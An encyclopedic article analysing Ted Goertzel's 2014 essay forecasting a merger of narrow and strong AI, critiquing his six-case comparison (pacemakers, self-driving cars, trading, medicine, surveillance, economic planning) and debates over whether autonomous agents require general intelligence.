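# Ted Goertzel's essay "The path to more general artificial intelligence"

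## The essay, its author and its setting

"The path to more general artificial intelligence" is a 2014 essay by the American sociologist Ted Goertzel about the direction of research in artificial intelligence (AI). Goertzel compared six areas of applied AI, among them heart pacemakers and self-driving cars, and concluded that the next period of development would require merging narrow AI, software that does one kind of task, with strong AI, which aims at broad, human-like ability. He expected the field to depend more and more on strong AI for at least a decade, and more likely for 25 years.

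Goertzel wrote two abstracts of the essay, one for the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* and one for *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a book that reprinted it. The philosopher Vincent C. Müller edited both volumes. He described the argument in one sentence in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014) and in another in his 2016 editorial, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Everything attributed to the essay below comes from these short texts, not the full essay, and steps that fill gaps in Goertzel's reasoning are labeled as reconstructions.

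Goertzel came to AI from outside computer science. He is an emeritus professor of sociology at Rutgers University–Camden in New Jersey, and the articles on *Ted Goertzel's Home Page* deal mostly with Brazilian politics, conspiracy theories, militarism and murder. In a 2002 article for the *Skeptical Inquirer*, he attacked econometrics, the statistical modelling of economic and social data, as "junk science", citing studies of how gun laws, executions, abortion and imprisonment affect homicide rates. With four co-authors he also wrote a small-N comparison of homicide, which looks for patterns across a few cases, each studied in moderate detail. He applied the same method to AI, probably partly because he distrusted statistical models, though he gives no such reason in either abstract.

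He is also the father of Ben Goertzel, a leading figure in the small field of artificial general intelligence (AGI), as its researchers call the aim of strong AI. According to AcademicInfluence.com's *Ted Goertzel*, the two wrote a book about the chemist Linus Pauling together in 1995. Twenty years later they edited *The End of the Beginning*, a 738-page collection about life on the brink of a "singularity", a time when machines become vastly more intelligent than people. Francis Heylighen (2015) circulated its table of contents in *Book "The End of the Beginning" finally published!*. Father and son wrote the opening chapter, on predicting the age of "post-human intelligences", and later chapters cover socialism and sousveillance (the recording of events or of the powerful by ordinary people), which are also among the essay's six cases. The same announcement describes Ben Goertzel as chairman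 of the Artificial General Intelligence Society and of an AI software company. Ted Goertzel's 2016 abstract opens with the complaint that public interest and support had lagged for strong AI, his son's field.

Goertzel's sympathies were clear before the essay was published. In May 2013, between the conference and publication, he gave five stars to *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays for and against the idea of a singularity. He wrote that many of the sceptics in it "demolish straw men". He thought they were perhaps most convincing on timing, but that this criticism applied more to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's popular writing than to the essays in the volume. These sympathies are a reason to look closely at how he chose his cases, though they don't count against his argument.

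### Narrow AI, strong AI and AGI around 2012

Ted Goertzel defines neither narrow AI nor strong AI in his abstracts, but a standard account of narrow AI already existed, which his son had written with Pennachin. *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* applied the term to programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra or theorem proving. Medicine and driving are among Ted Goertzel's six cases, so he was looking for a need for general intelligence in areas his son had listed as examples of narrow AI.

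The term "strong AI" had two meanings. Martin Proulx's 2007 summary of a paper by Ben Goertzel reports that Kurzweil used it for AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The philosopher John Searle had used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. Ben Goertzel preferred "AGI" because it avoided this confusion. AGI is AI that can handle a wide range of tasks at about the human level or above, and whether such a system would have a mind is a separate question. Ted Goertzel kept the label "strong AI", but nothing in either abstract depends on minds or consciousness, so Kurzweil's sense fits.

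Goertzel's title refers to "more general" AI, and generality is a matter of degree. A program can be far more general than a chess engine and still be much less general than a person. Goertzel does not say in the abstracts how general a system must be to count as a contribution from strong AI. That threshold matters a good deal in judging his forecast.

The AGI researchers saw themselves as returning to AI's original goal. In the 1955 proposal for a summer research project at Dartmouth College, the field's founders had set out to build machines with general intelligence. By 2012, Müller observed, nearly all work in the field was on specialised technology, much of which was no longer called AI. The organisers of that year's AGI conference attributed this shift to the difficulty of the original task. In their programme, on PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)*,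 they wrote that most researchers had spent the last few decades on "specific, highly constrained tasks", and that more and more of them now thought a return to the original goal was both necessary and feasible.

Their reasons for wanting the return were partly scientific. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, three AGI researchers, argued that AI and cognitive science had each all but abandoned intelligence as a subject in favour of a more limited version of it. They found this understandable, but thought both fields had lost much of their power to explain what intelligence is as a result. There was also a feeling that the time was right. An introduction to the field on Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* describes how well-known AI researchers used the discipline's anniversaries to call for a return to its original goal, and lists several optimistic books, including works from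 2005 and 2006 by Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and Ben Goertzel. Müller wrote that the community considered existing approaches "in principle sufficient" to reach human-level intelligence in the foreseeable future.

The AGI community was small. About 150 people attended its main meeting in 2012. Ben Goertzel opened the meeting and wrote or co-wrote three of the papers. Three of the six regular sessions dealt with cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole mind, including memory, perception and motivation. Two more dealt with mathematical theories of intelligence, including work on AIXI, a formal ideal of an agent that learns to act well in an unknown environment. Anyone there who heard that applied AI would soon need "contributions from strong AI" would have thought first of work like this.

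### From a conference in Oxford to a book

The essay came out of a second meeting, AGI-Impacts, on the consequences of AGI. The Future of Humanity Institute and a sister programme at Oxford held it at St Anne's College on 10 and 11 December 2012. In the call for papers on Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence*, the organisers asked for abstracts of 400 to 800 words by the end of August 2012 and promised a special issue of the journal for 2013. The first question on their list was how best to predict the impact of future intelligent machines.

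The issue appeared a year late. The organisers had received 39 submissions and accepted 11 after double-blind review. Those 11 papers and two keynote talks yielded nine articles after Müller did a further review and checked them with plagiarism software. He dropped "impacts" from the title because so many of the authors had written about risks. Judging by the abstracts, Goertzel's essay is not obviously about risk. It fits the volume because, as Müller argued, the risks of general AI are more urgent if there is a real chance of building it within decades, so the prospects needed discussion too.

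Müller treated two of the nine articles as being about prediction. One is Ted Goertzel's essay. In the other, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh tested five famous predictions about AI, by both optimists and critics, and found them poor, especially the optimistic ones. Goertzel's forecast comes directly after that article. His essay runs from page 343 to page 354 of volume 26, issue 3, according to the contents list in Müller (2014), *Risks of artificial general intelligence*. With an introduction and conclusions to fit in as well, each of its six case histories gets less than two pages on average. Ben Goertzel's article, on a design for an AI that would keep its original benevolent goals while it improved itself, starts on page 391.

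Müller counted about 20,000 downloads of the issue's papers in the first year. Three of the journal's five most downloaded papers came from the issue, though he does not say which three. The publishers suggested a book, and CRC Press published it in 2016 with Goertzel's essay as chapter 4 and his son's as chapter 7. In one of the two new chapters, Mark Bishop argued that machines will never reach superintelligence, because they will lack consciousness, understanding and insight, and that people should worry about nearer dangers such as military AI.

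In his new editorial Müller also described an older dispute that bears on Goertzel's kind of argument. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had compared claims of progress in AI to the claim that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. He meant that a real success at a limited task may be no step towards a general one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied, in effect, that a record of failed predictions does not make general AI impossible. Müller thought both were right. If the abstracts are a fair guide, Goertzel avoided Dreyfus's objection by arguing that narrow tools would need help from research on general intelligence to go further, rather than that narrow successes would add up to general intelligence.

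The essay seems to have drawn little comment. Müller's one-sentence summary is almost the same in both editorials. CRC Press said in its publicity for *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that Goertzel "explains how to succeed in the design of artificial agents", which matches neither of his abstracts. No later work discussing the argument at length has been found, although other writers may well have cited it in passing.

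### The two abstracts

The journal abstract, reposted on the Lifeboat Foundation's page *The path to more general artificial intelligence*, summarizes the argument. Goertzel writes that programmers want to move beyond "narrowly defined tools" to software agents that can cope with complex environments. Software agents are programs that choose and carry out actions by themselves in pursuit of a goal. Building such agents, he says, will require narrow and strong AI to merge. He argues that the time is right because computer power and the available streams of data had grown exponentially over the previous 25 years, and researchers had come to understand "the complex logic of intelligence" better.

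The argument for a merger depends on an unstated premise, that narrow methods cannot produce independent agents by themselves, however much computing power and data they have. Goertzel presumably thought his cases showed this. The second half of the abstract cannot supply the premise, because the growth in computing power and data helps narrow AI as much as it helps strong AI. At most, it shows that a merger had become easier to attempt.

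In the book abstract, Ted Goertzel instead begins by saying that support for strong AI has lagged because optimistic predictions have often failed and because progress is hard to measure or demonstrate. The AGI researchers agreed with him about measurement. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, had looked for a pragmatic goal against which to measure progress, and at the Oxford meeting Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach led a discussion of whether a single roadmap could serve several rival approaches. Ted Goertzel cites the failed predictions to explain the lack of support, but a sceptic would say that they are also evidence about strong AI itself, and that the public had drawn a sensible conclusion from them.

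After this opening, Goertzel gives the forecast of a decade to 25 years, which he calls a hypothesis, and then describes the small-N method, which takes up most of the abstract. The forecast is new to the abstract but not to the essay, because Müller had already reported it in 2014 in nearly the same words. The forecast period therefore starts in 2014 at the latest. Goertzel also looked back on 25 years of growth in the journal abstract, but he does not connect the two figures.

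The central claim also differs between the two versions. In the journal version, Goertzel claims that narrow and strong AI have to merge, which one could in principle confirm by pointing to a system in which they had merged. In the book version, he claims that AI will be "increasingly dependent on contributions from strong AI", a trend that is much harder to check. He doesn't predict in either version that anyone will have built AGI by a given date. A reader in 2039 could find Goertzel right even if no human-level machine existed, provided that applied AI had come to rely more and more on research aimed at building one.

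The later abstract also omits the merger, the software agents and the growth in computing power. The journal abstract names six applications: self-driving cars, heart pacemakers, computer trading, medical AI, the planning of socialist economies, and surveillance together with sousveillance. In the later abstract, Goertzel refers only to "several practical domains", which he says he selected to illustrate different processes, risks and benefits.

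## The six applications compared, and what six cases can show

Goertzel credits his method, small-N analysis, to a fellow sociologist, Abbott (2004), whose *Methods of Discovery* sorts research by how many cases it covers. A case study examines one example in great detail, a large-N study draws general conclusions from many cases, usually picked at random, and small-N analysis falls between the two.

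Goertzel describes a four-step procedure. The researcher picks a few cases that differ from one another. He does no new research on them, relying instead on specialists who have followed each case over a long period. He then compares their accounts and looks for a pattern. He offers the pattern as a hypothesis and a guide to further research, and refers readers who want more depth to the original case studies.

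The reason for choosing varied cases goes back to the philosopher John Stuart Mill. In his "method of agreement" (1843), a researcher compares cases that share an outcome but differ in most other ways, so anything else they share is a possible cause. In his "method of difference", the researcher compares cases that are alike in most ways but have different outcomes, and looks for what else differs. Mill doubted that either method could establish causes outside the physical sciences.

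Abbott's book is also mainly a guide to having ideas. He calls its subject heuristic, the moves social scientists use to find something new to say, and he leaves telling good ideas from bad ones to the last chapter. Goertzel's use of the method fits the book's purpose as long as he treats his conclusion as a hypothesis.

### Six applications up to 2014

Neither of Goertzel's abstracts describes the individual cases. Other writers have told the cases' histories, but readers must infer how each case supports his thesis. The political scientists George and Bennett, in *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences*, recommend a "structured, focused comparison", in which the researcher asks the same few questions about every case. Three questions suit Goertzel's thesis: what the software did, how open its setting was, and how far it acted without human involvement. A setting is open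 if the designers cannot list in advance everything that might happen in it.

| Application | What the software did by about 2014 | Setting | Action without a person | Likely role in the argument (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart pacemakers | Timed electrical pulses to the heart | Closed; essentially one signal | Full, within limits set by a doctor | Narrow AI is enough in a closed setting |
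| Computer-based trading | Placed and cancelled orders | Few kinds of data, but rivals that react | Full, within limits set by the firm | Independent action brings new risks |
| Self-driving cars | Steered and braked on mapped roads | Open | Partial; a test driver sat ready | Narrow methods are nearing their limits |
| AI in medicine | Suggested diagnoses and treatments | Open | None; doctors decided | Good advice needs wider understanding |
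| Surveillance and sousveillance | Matched faces, number plates and records | Open | Little; people acted on its alerts | Data outgrow the tools for interpreting them |
| Socialist economic planning | Processed production figures in a few experiments | Very open | None; officials decided | The task is too broad for a narrow tool |

### The pacemaker and the self-driving car

The first implanted pacemakers, from 1958 on, sent out pulses at a fixed rate whatever the heart was doing. The "demand" pacemakers of the 1960s send a pulse only when the heart doesn't beat in time. A wire picks up the heart's electrical activity, and a timer restarts after each beat. If the doctor has set a minimum of 60 beats a minute, the timer runs for one second. If no natural beat occurs within that second, the device sends a pulse and restarts the timer. At that setting, this cycle can repeat more than 86,000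 times a day without supervision. Later models added refinements such as a motion sensor that raises the rate during exercise.

By this measure the pacemaker was the most independent of the six applications, and it was also the simplest. Its setting isn't perfectly closed, since the device can mistake a strong electromagnetic field for a heartbeat and hold back a pulse that the patient needs. Manufacturers therefore made it pace at a fixed rate when it picks up continuous noise. Such problems are few enough for engineers to list them and test a remedy for each.

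No engineer could write such a list for a car. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best one got stuck after little more than seven. Five vehicles finished the next year's race. Google started its own project in 2009, and by April 2014 its cars had driven almost 700,000 miles by themselves, with a person at the wheel ready to take over. The software repeated a loop many times a second. It located the car on a detailed map that Google had made beforehand, used lasers, radar and cameras to find other road users, predicted where they would go, chose a path, and adjusted the steering and speed.

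An open setting causes the most trouble at the prediction step, because people do things that no designer has thought of. In a 2015 talk, Chris Urmson, who then led the project, described one of the cars coming upon a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck around the road.

Goertzel presumably concluded that software needs broader abilities once its designers can no longer foresee the situations it will face. The contrast supports him up to a point, because independence was easy to achieve where few events were possible and hard where many were. But Urmson's car coped with the wheelchair and the duck by slowing down, much as a pacemaker falls back on a fixed rate when the signal makes no sense. A narrow program with a cautious default can handle some situations that nobody foresaw, although braking is a less reliable default on a motorway than steady pacing is in a heart.

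The two machines are also a poor pair for Mill's method of difference because they differ in age, cost, regulation and the number of people they can injure, as well as in the openness of their settings. Any of these differences might help explain why one had operated autonomously for decades while the other still had a driver in the seat.

### Trading, medicine, surveillance and planning

Trading software complicates the pattern, because it already acted alone in a setting that was far from calm. At the Oxford conference where Goertzel's essay originated, Omohundro (2012), in *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, named "rapid financial transactions" alongside self-driving vehicles and military drones as technologies that would make some of their own decisions. Trading programs were already buying and selling in thousandths of a second, too fast for a person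 to approve each order. Their inputs were narrow, mostly prices and orders, but other programs reacted to every move they made.

On 6 May 2010, an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, with instructions to keep pace with 9 percent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. According to the US market regulators, high-speed traders began passing the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points below its opening level, then recovered much of the loss within minutes. This is a clear example of software pursuing a narrow goal without understanding its surroundings. Regulators responded with a remedy that was also narrow, introducing automatic trading pauses for single shares whose prices moved too far too fast.

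Medicine has the longest history of AI research among the six applications. The computer scientist Casimir Kulikowski, who took part in that research at Rutgers, Goertzel's university, describes it in *Beginnings of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (AIM)* (2019). In the 1970s several American groups built expert systems, programs that apply knowledge gathered from human specialists. MYCIN, at Stanford, used rules and a numerical measure of confidence to advise on drugs for infections. CASNET, at Rutgers, modelled the causes of glaucoma, a group of eye diseases. INTERNIST, at Pittsburgh, covered all of internal medicine, drew mainly on the knowledge of one physician, Jack Myers, and took many years to develop.

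The prototypes performed well, but most doctors weren't ready to use them. Kulikowski blames time pressure in clinics and the great effort of keeping the programs' knowledge up to date, and says that most of the systems ended up as teaching aids. The difficulty of updating them fits Goertzel's thesis, since a system that could read and understand new research would not need people to update it by hand, but time pressure has little to do with intelligence. Kulikowski also calls his account a personal reflection by someone still active in the field, and a small-N study that relies on specialists takes on their loyalties as well as their knowledge.

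Surveillance software mostly picked things out for people to look at. After the bombing of the Boston Marathon in April 2013, facial recognition failed to identify the two brothers responsible, although official databases held photographs of both. Investigators picked them out of the footage by eye. Much of the material came from spectators' phones and cameras, which is sousveillance in a loose sense, and amateur detectives studying such pictures on Reddit accused innocent people. The number of images from cameras and phones had grown much faster than software's ability to interpret them. Goertzel may have had this in mind when he wrote of growing data streams, though in his abstract he presents them as an opportunity.

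Socialist planning differs from the other five applications because hardly any working software existed. In 1967 the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that a computer could solve in under a second the equations that a market solves by trial and error. Soviet scientists proposed a national computer network to manage the economy, but the government never built it in full. The nearest thing to a trial was Project Cybersyn, which ran in Chile from 1971 to 1973. State-owned factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, where a program compared them with expected values and alerted managers to anything unusual. The managers then decided what to do. The project ended with the military coup of September 1973, before anyone could find out how much more it could do.

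The six histories suggest, as a rough rule, that by 2014 software acted alone where only a few kinds of input mattered and advised or worked under supervision where many did. All six were histories of narrow AI. This agrees with *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, where Müller summarizes Goertzel as granting that most progress so far had been in narrow AI.

### Too many causes, too few cases

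But the histories offer about as many possible explanations for this rule as there are cases. Software may have stayed under supervision because it lacked general intelligence, good sensors or enough data, or because the law required a person in charge. Doctors had no time to use it, and in Chile the army intervened.

Political scientists call this the problem of "many variables, small N", a phrase from Arend Lijphart. Collier (1993) explains in *The Comparative Method* that a statistical comparison rapidly loses its power to decide between explanations as the number of explanations approaches the number of cases. Lijphart suggested adding cases, choosing cases that match more closely, or cutting the number of variables. Goertzel wanted variety, so he did the opposite of choosing closely matched cases. Lijphart also advised researchers, where possible, to form a hypothesis by comparing a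 few cases and then test it statistically on as large a sample as they could find. Goertzel stops after the first stage, and to his credit he labels the result correctly.

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson was harsher. In 1991 he invented an example in which two drunk drivers both run a red light. One crashes into a car coming from the right, while the other meets no traffic and gets home. Since drink and the red light are present in both cases, Mill's method of difference rules them out as causes and attributes the crash entirely to the other car. Lieberson argued that the method only works if causes always have the same effect, if they don't act in combination, and if the researcher has left nothing out. None of these conditions holds for technology. Better sensors, for instance, may improve a car little without better software but a great deal with it.

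Defenders of case studies reply that Lieberson treats each case as one row in a table. They propose process tracing instead, in which the researcher reconstructs the chain of events within a case and looks for evidence of each link. Someone who reconstructs the crash second by second can find that the drunk driver braked too late, which a table of two accidents would not show. On this view, the quality of the evidence within each case matters more than the number of cases. Goertzel's method allows for process tracing because he draws on long histories.

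To support Goertzel's thesis, his cases would need to show roughly four steps, in which a narrow tool reaches a limit, its developers trace the limit to a lack of general ability, they borrow from research on strong AI, and the tool then acts more independently. The first step is easy to find. The third is missing from the medical history, where developers who ran into trouble with hand-written knowledge turned to statistics, machine learning and data mining. Kulikowski even credits the medical expert systems of the 1970s with changing the approach of AI research as a whole, so influence also ran from narrow tools to the wider field. The early self-driving cars also improved through better maps and sensors and machine learning for particular tasks, rather than through designs for a whole mind.

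Goertzel could reasonably answer that he was predicting the next stage, and that we should expect a break with the past. But in that case the histories are evidence only that narrow tools had run into limits, not that strong AI was the way past them.

### The choice of cases

The political scientist Barbara Geddes raised a different problem in 1990. Scholars had noticed that governments in fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan repressed trade unions, and some concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes looked at a much wider range of developing countries, the link largely disappeared. The earlier scholars had picked countries for their fast growth and never checked whether slow-growing ones repressed their unions too.

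Goertzel is only partly open to this criticism, because he didn't choose only confirming examples. He included the pacemaker, for which narrow AI seems to have been quite sufficient. Still, he doesn't say in the abstracts which applications he considered and rejected. Spam filters and machines that read handwritten addresses handled messy, unpredictable material for years using narrow methods, and either would have made a harder test. He seems to have chosen planning and sousveillance, which also appear in the collection he edited with his son, as much out of personal interest as to represent applied AI.

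Choosing cases by their outcome is defensible when a researcher claims that a condition is necessary for some result, because the claim can be tested by checking whether the condition was present in every case where the result occurred. Goertzel makes this kind of claim when he says that independent agents in complex environments "will require" a merger with strong AI. But by 2014 his six cases included almost no such agents. Only trading programs came close, and they had done so without strong AI. They are a counterexample if trading counts as a complex environment; otherwise, the six cases contain no example that could test the claim.

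Abbott writes that an explanation that lets people intervene works best where there is a "narrow neck" of necessary causality, such as the single germ behind an infectious disease. Cancer and heart disease are harder to fight because they have many small causes, and he thinks few social phenomena have such a neck. Goertzel in effect proposes that general intelligence is the narrow neck for six very different technologies. The variety of the cases makes this bold claim less likely, because a pacemaker, a share-trading program and a planned economy ran into such different obstacles.

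The variety of the six applications raises another difficulty, which the political scientist Giovanni Sartori called conceptual stretching. As Collier describes it, when researchers extend a concept to new cases, some of its meaning no longer fits, and a concept loose enough to fit everything may no longer bring out the contrasts that matter. Calling both a pacemaker's timer and the management of a national economy "applied AI" comes close to conceptual stretching. Collier treats the problem as a reason to study fewer cases more carefully, but so short an essay has little room to examine six histories in that way.

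### Testing the pattern and dating the forecast

Collier also reports that Theda Skocpol and Margaret Somers distinguish three kinds of comparison. The first tests an explanation by examining how causes and outcomes vary together across cases. The second highlights contrasts between contexts. The third, which they call the parallel demonstration of theory, shows that one set of ideas sheds light on several cases, and Collier notes that it involves no real test. Goertzel's abstract describes cases selected "to illustrate", which suggests a parallel demonstration. In the research cycle that Skocpol and Somers describe, other scholars would then look for conditions under which the theory fails.

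To do that, they would need to know what failure looks like, and Goertzel's terms don't make this clear. If a car drives itself across a busy city with nobody inside, one reader will say that narrow AI has done what he thought it couldn't, while another will say that the software must contain some general intelligence and so supports his thesis. In *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) class the self-driving vehicles of Tesla and Uber as narrow AI, but they also say that narrow systems have typically served as tools while an AGI would be an autonomous agent. If autonomy is part of what makes a system general, then independent agents need general intelligence by definition, and the history of pacemakers or cars can't be evidence for or against the thesis. The thesis only becomes testable if someone defines contributions from strong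 AI separately, for example as methods that came out of research aimed at general intelligence.

Given these objections, the six cases are enough to suggest that openness makes independence harder, and to make the role of strong AI worth investigating, but they are too few and too mixed to show that strong AI is necessary. They support Goertzel's forecast of ten to 25 years even less, because a comparison of this kind can at best show what a technology needs, not when it will get it. The applications also developed at different speeds. Self-driving vehicles went from covering seven miles of desert to driving in ordinary Californian traffic in ten years, while medical expert systems had existed for about forty years by 2014 without becoming a routine part of most doctors' work.

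The specialists behind the case studies can't fill this gap either. They may know the history of pacemakers or trading very well, but Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, concluded from five famous predictions that expert judgement about AI timelines is generally poor and that predictions of every type need greater uncertainty. Five cases are also a small sample, although earlier research on expert competence agreed with their result. Goertzel's wide range allows for some uncertainty about how long the dependence on strong AI would last, but not for the possibility that the dependence would never begin.

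## Whether software that acts independently needs general intelligence

Ted Goertzel's central argument has three premises and a conclusion. The first two premises and the conclusion follow the journal abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. The third premise is unstated in the abstract and is reconstructed here.

1. Applied AI has so far produced narrowly defined tools.
2. Programmers now want software agents that act independently in complex environments.
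3. Narrow methods alone cannot supply such agents.

Therefore, the next period of development will require a merging of narrow and strong AI.

Someone could accept all three premises and still doubt the conclusion. Programmers may want agents and fail to get them, so the premises show at most what success would require. The argument also assumes that strong AI has whatever narrow methods lack, although the field had few working systems in 2014.

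### Independence without generality

The phrase "narrowly defined tools" combines two properties, being narrow and being a tool. In debates about AI risk, a program is a tool if it only gives information and leaves the action to a person. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes a definition by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in which a tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity and displays the answer, while an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores several routes and shows the best one. A car that chose its route in the same way and then drove it would be an agent.

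By this definition, an agent can be narrow or broad. A pacemaker is an agent because it acts without anyone's approval, and it needs little more than a timer. Trading programs were agents too. The first premise is therefore roughly true if it means that applied AI was narrow, but false if it means that applied AI consisted only of tools. A program can also be broad without being an agent, like a chatbot that answers questions about law, cooking and chemistry but cannot take actions such as sending an email.

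The pacemaker shows that independence alone doesn't demand general intelligence. If Goertzel is right, the demand must come from the complexity of the environment.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Karnofsky thought people should picture a future general AI as a tool by default. Gwern disagrees, partly for economic reasons. As software gets faster, waiting for human approval slows the process by a larger factor. Suppose a program takes one second to choose an action and a person takes another second to approve it. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If engineers first make the program ten times faster, the process takes 1.1 seconds and the person accounts for 91 percent of that time, so removing the person makes it eleven times faster.

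This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the gain from speeding up one step is limited by the time the other steps take. Gwern applies it to high-speed trading. If a human overseer caused half the delay in each decision, speeding up the rest of the system could never make it more than twice as fast. A firm that kept the overseer would lose to a competitor without one.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of chess programs. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders, while later players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

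Customers also push companies to build agents, because most of them want a result rather than advice. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI companies are building agents because it makes business sense and users want them. Yudkowsky and Soares think building agents is dangerous, so they have no commercial reason to exaggerate the demand.

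*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could come to act independently. If someone asks an AI tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, the plan will probably give the AI something to do, because the AI is one of those resources.

Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change in some fields. Medicine is the obvious example among Goertzel's six cases. Müller raised a more basic doubt in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*. He wrote that the classic critics of AI and more recent cognitive science had given reasons to think full agency unlikely, and he asked whether anything could really have goals if it could not feel pleasure or pain. But Goertzel's software agents don't need goals in that sense, because they only have to choose and carry out steps towards a goal that someone has set.

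The second premise is therefore well supported, but the evidence for it does not support the third. Chess and trading programs took over from people without becoming more general. Competition favors software that acts independently, and generality is an advantage only where a narrow program would act badly.

Another of Gwern's arguments comes closer to linking agency with intelligence. A system that can act can also choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up. Similarly, a medical trial that adapts to its early results can often reach an answer with fewer patients than a trial of fixed size. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

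This is a reason to expect agents to be more capable, though not necessarily more general, since a chess program that chooses its own practice games still only plays chess. Large language models also complicate the argument, because they got much of their breadth by learning to predict huge amounts of text that people had already written, and developers turned them into agents afterwards.

### Many narrow services in place of one general agent

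Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the most developed case against the third premise in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. Developers can build each service separately and combine them. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for instance, would contain separate components for vision, planning and speech.

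New kinds of task will always turn up, but Drexler argues that developing a new service is itself a service, which AI can increasingly perform. A collection of specialised systems could then grow to cover any task without any one of them becoming a general agent. He compares the collection to a company, where chemists, accountants and engineers achieve together what none of them could alone.

Drexler also suggests how such a collection could send each task to a suitable service. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as long lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar things. A system could represent tasks and services in the same way and pass each task to the service whose list is closest. If no service was close enough, the task would go to a slower system that trains a new service. Drexler notes that the Chinese retailer Alibaba was already using such matching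 to recommend products, at a scale of billions of items and customers.

If Drexler's model could work, software could cope with complex environments without a general agent. But the narrow parts would still need something to coordinate them and to develop new services, and Drexler concludes that the complete collection "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence". One could even call this a merging of narrow and strong AI, because narrow parts make up a general whole.

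The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his reply, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. He had no objection to a system with parts, but he argued that parts with roles people can specify and understand would be less competitive than parts whose roles emerge in training, because people don't know the best internal structure.

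Ngo added that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of their work. If many services need the same faculties, building them once, in a single system, takes less work. Whatever system combines the services for an unfamiliar task would itself have to be general, because it would need a broad understanding of the world.

Even so, Ngo agreed with Drexler on much. He thought it plausible that specialised services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman general system. A program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough for most cases without understanding law as they do. That would weaken Goertzel's argument, because narrow methods alone would be enough for most of this work.

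Developments after 2019 supported Ngo's view of the shared faculties. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after Drexler's report, faults it for leaving out foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt cheaply to many tasks. In the essay's invented example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion. The two methods cost the same for one task, but for ten tasks, separate systems cost $10 trillion and the general model with its adaptations costs just over $1 trillion.

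Specialisation persists in this account. General models cost more to run, so companies have a reason to shrink them for simple jobs such as translation and to keep them broad for jobs like running a business. Drexler has since accepted that language models put broad abilities in a single system, but points out that developers still adapt them to particular roles.

The third premise is too strong. Nobody has shown that narrow methods can't produce independent agents for complex environments, given enough money and enough separate systems. Ngo's reply and the costs of foundation models support the weaker claim that general systems are a cheaper way to build such agents. Goertzel could still argue for a trend towards generality, but it would depend on costs and could stop wherever a specialised system is good enough.

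### Three meanings of "contributions from strong AI"

Goertzel's conclusion also depends on what counts as a contribution from strong AI. At least three readings are possible.

| What counts as a contribution | What merging would mean | What Goertzel's thesis then says |
|---|---|---|
| Designs from the AGI research community | Putting such a design inside an applied product | Applied AI will need the community's architectures |
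| Any method that researchers pursued with generality as their aim | Building specialised products on that research | Applied AI will need research aimed at generality, whoever does it |
| Any system that turns out to be general | Adapting a general system to one job, or connecting it to narrow programs | Independent agents will be general systems |

The first reading fits the conference where the essay began. Ben Goertzel (2014) surveyed the community's designs in the same year and found four broad types. Symbolic designs reason with explicit facts and rules. Emergentist designs use many simple elements, from which intelligence is supposed to arise as in a brain. Hybrid designs combine the two, and universalist designs start from a mathematical ideal such as AIXI.

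Ben Goertzel's design, OpenCogPrime, gave each type of memory its own mechanisms and connected them so that each could help when another had too many possibilities to search. According to DynaPsych's *Table of Contents*, on his website, a partial version controlled virtual pets and drew new conclusions from relations extracted from text. If Ted Goertzel meant that applied AI would come to depend on architectures like this, he has been wrong so far, since the leading software agents of 2026 run on large language models.

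Ted Goertzel's argument is much stronger if the aim of the research is what counts. Shane Legg, who came from the AGI community and helped to popularise its name, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to pursue general intelligence. OpenAI has the same goal, and many specialised products now rely on models from these companies and their competitors. The AGI community seems to have contributed people and an ambition more than designs.

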